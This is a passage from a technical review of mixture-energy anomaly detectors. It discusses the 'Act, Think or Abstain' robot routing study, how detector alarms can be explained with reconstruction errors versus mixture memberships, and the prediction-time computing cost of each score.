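*Act, Think or Abstain* tests a Gaussian mixture on the internal features of models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It reduces the features to 64 principal components and fits three Gaussians to examples of tasks that the robot completed. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest Gaussian, not the full energy.

A small network, the router, uses the score to decide whether the robot acts, refuses the task, or first has its language model describe the scene and adds the description to the instruction. The table gives F1 averaged over these three decisions for two control models, SmolVLA and $\pi_0$.

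| What the router receives | SmolVLA | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture distance, image and instruction features | 0.858 | 0.875 |
| Mixture distance, image features | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour, image features | 0.739 | 0.746 |
| Mixture distance, instruction features | 0.548 | 0.550 |
| The reduced features themselves | 0.655 | 0.660 |

The second and third rows use the same features, so the encoder does not explain the gap of about 0.10. However, the two methods were not tuned equally, because the paper chose the number of mixture components by F1 on labelled successes and failures but fixed the number of neighbours at one. Part of the gap may come from scaling, since only the mixture distance scales each direction by its variance.

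The study has no reconstruction baseline, and the router needs labelled failures for training. The training examples for the middle decision are artificial blends of the features of successful and failed tasks. The F1 scores therefore show that the distance is a useful input to a trained classifier, but not how well a simple threshold on the distance would work.

The detector also ran on a physical robot arm doing table-top tasks. Without it, the robot succeeded in 40 of 90 attempts. With it, the robot refused 40 attempts and succeeded in 48 of the other 50. By the paper's count, 34 of the refusals prevented a failure. The average time per attempt fell from 171 to 71 seconds, mainly because the robot no longer spent minutes on tasks it could not do. The extra successes probably come from the added scene descriptions, since a detector can only stop an attempt.

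Of these studies, only this one used a mixture score to control a physical system, in a laboratory test with 30 tasks chosen in advance. The fan, video, claims and network studies scored stored data, and the collision study scored simulations. None of the studies followed a mixture-energy detector in routine operation, where staff respond to its alarms and the normal data change over months.

### Explaining an alarm

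An operator who receives an alarm usually wants to know what is wrong with the input. Squared reconstruction error is a sum with one term for each input value, so a program can list the attributes or highlight the pixels that contributed most. These contributions can be misleading, because one wrong value changes the code and therefore the whole reconstruction. In the first toy example, the autoencoder rebuilds (3, 1) as (2, 2), so both coordinates have an error of 1. If a faulty sensor had changed the second coordinate from 3 to 1, both sensors would appear equally faulty.

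Mixture energy offers a different explanation: the memberships show which component fits the input best, and the Mahalanobis distance shows how far the input is from it. If analysts have named the components, an alarm could report that a connection most resembles the nightly backup but is nine standard deviations away from it. The program could also show training examples from that component.

A membership probability should always be reported with the input's distance from the cluster's mean. Memberships only compare the components with one another, so an input that fits none of them can still have a membership probability close to 1. In the four-point example, with clusters at −3 and 3, a code of 0.5 belongs to the second cluster with a probability above 0.9999, although it is five standard deviations from that cluster's mean.

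The energy score does not directly show which attributes of an input made it anomalous, because latent coordinates rarely have a plain meaning. One remedy is to compute the energy separately for parts of the input, as Fan and colleagues did with video patches. This locates the anomaly within the frame, but no more finely than a patch. Another is to decode the mean of the nearest mixture component and compare the result with the input, which requires keeping the decoder.

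Reconstruction error is harder to interpret when the autoencoder works on learned features. *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC* scores each event by the reconstruction error of its embedding, a vector produced by another network. A large error in one coordinate of that vector does not point to a particular particle or measurement, so the paper uses the mixture of known processes described earlier to explain anomalies.

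*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE* claims that the latent space makes results easier to interpret than reconstruction error does. That probably depends on what the operator needs to know. A technician looking for a broken sensor needs the individual reconstruction errors, while an analyst sorting hundreds of alarms may gain more from grouping them by mixture component. Joint energy condenses the reconstruction into a few error features, but the detector has already computed the full reconstruction, so it can display both the individual errors and the component.

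### Computing cost at prediction time

Latent-only energy is usually the cheapest of the three scores because it does not run the decoder. The number of multiplications needed to score one connection with DAGMM's KDD Cup network illustrates the difference:

| Score | Parts that run | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-only energy | encoder and mixture | about 9,300 |
| Reconstruction error | encoder and decoder | about 18,700 |
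| Joint energy | encoder, decoder and mixture | about 19,100 |

These counts come from the layer sizes, not from timings, and they leave out simpler operations such as additions. The mixture adds very little computation because it has four components and at most three features. A detector that uses latent-only energy can still run the decoder on the inputs it flags, to help explain them. If it flags 1% of inputs, this raises the average computation per input by about 1%.

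The computation for the mixture grows with the number of components and, for full covariances, with the square of the number of features. The stock-house detector, with 50 components and 32 features, uses about 28,000 multiplications per clip for the mixture alone. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, a separate full covariance for each class would take about 525 million multiplications per image. A shared covariance would take about 1.5 million, because the program can transform the features once and then compare them with every class mean.

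Scores that sample several codes take more computation. If a variational version of the KDD Cup network drew ten codes per connection and decoded each one, computing the joint energy would take more than five times as many multiplications as with a single code.

A fitted mixture also has an advantage over nearest-neighbour search, which takes more computation as the number of stored examples grows. With the robot study's 64 features, a full search of 15,885 stored vectors takes about a million multiplications, compared with about 6,400 for three full-covariance Gaussians. In the simulated tests of *Act, Think or Abstain*, the complete routing step delayed the robot's first action by 0.52 seconds when it chose to act at once, and by 1.6 seconds when it asked for a scene description. Almost none of that delay can come from the mixture's arithmetic, so most of it must come from extracting the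 features and running the other parts of the system. The check runs only once per task, before the robot moves, so it does not slow the control loop, but it also cannot react if someone moves an object halfway through.
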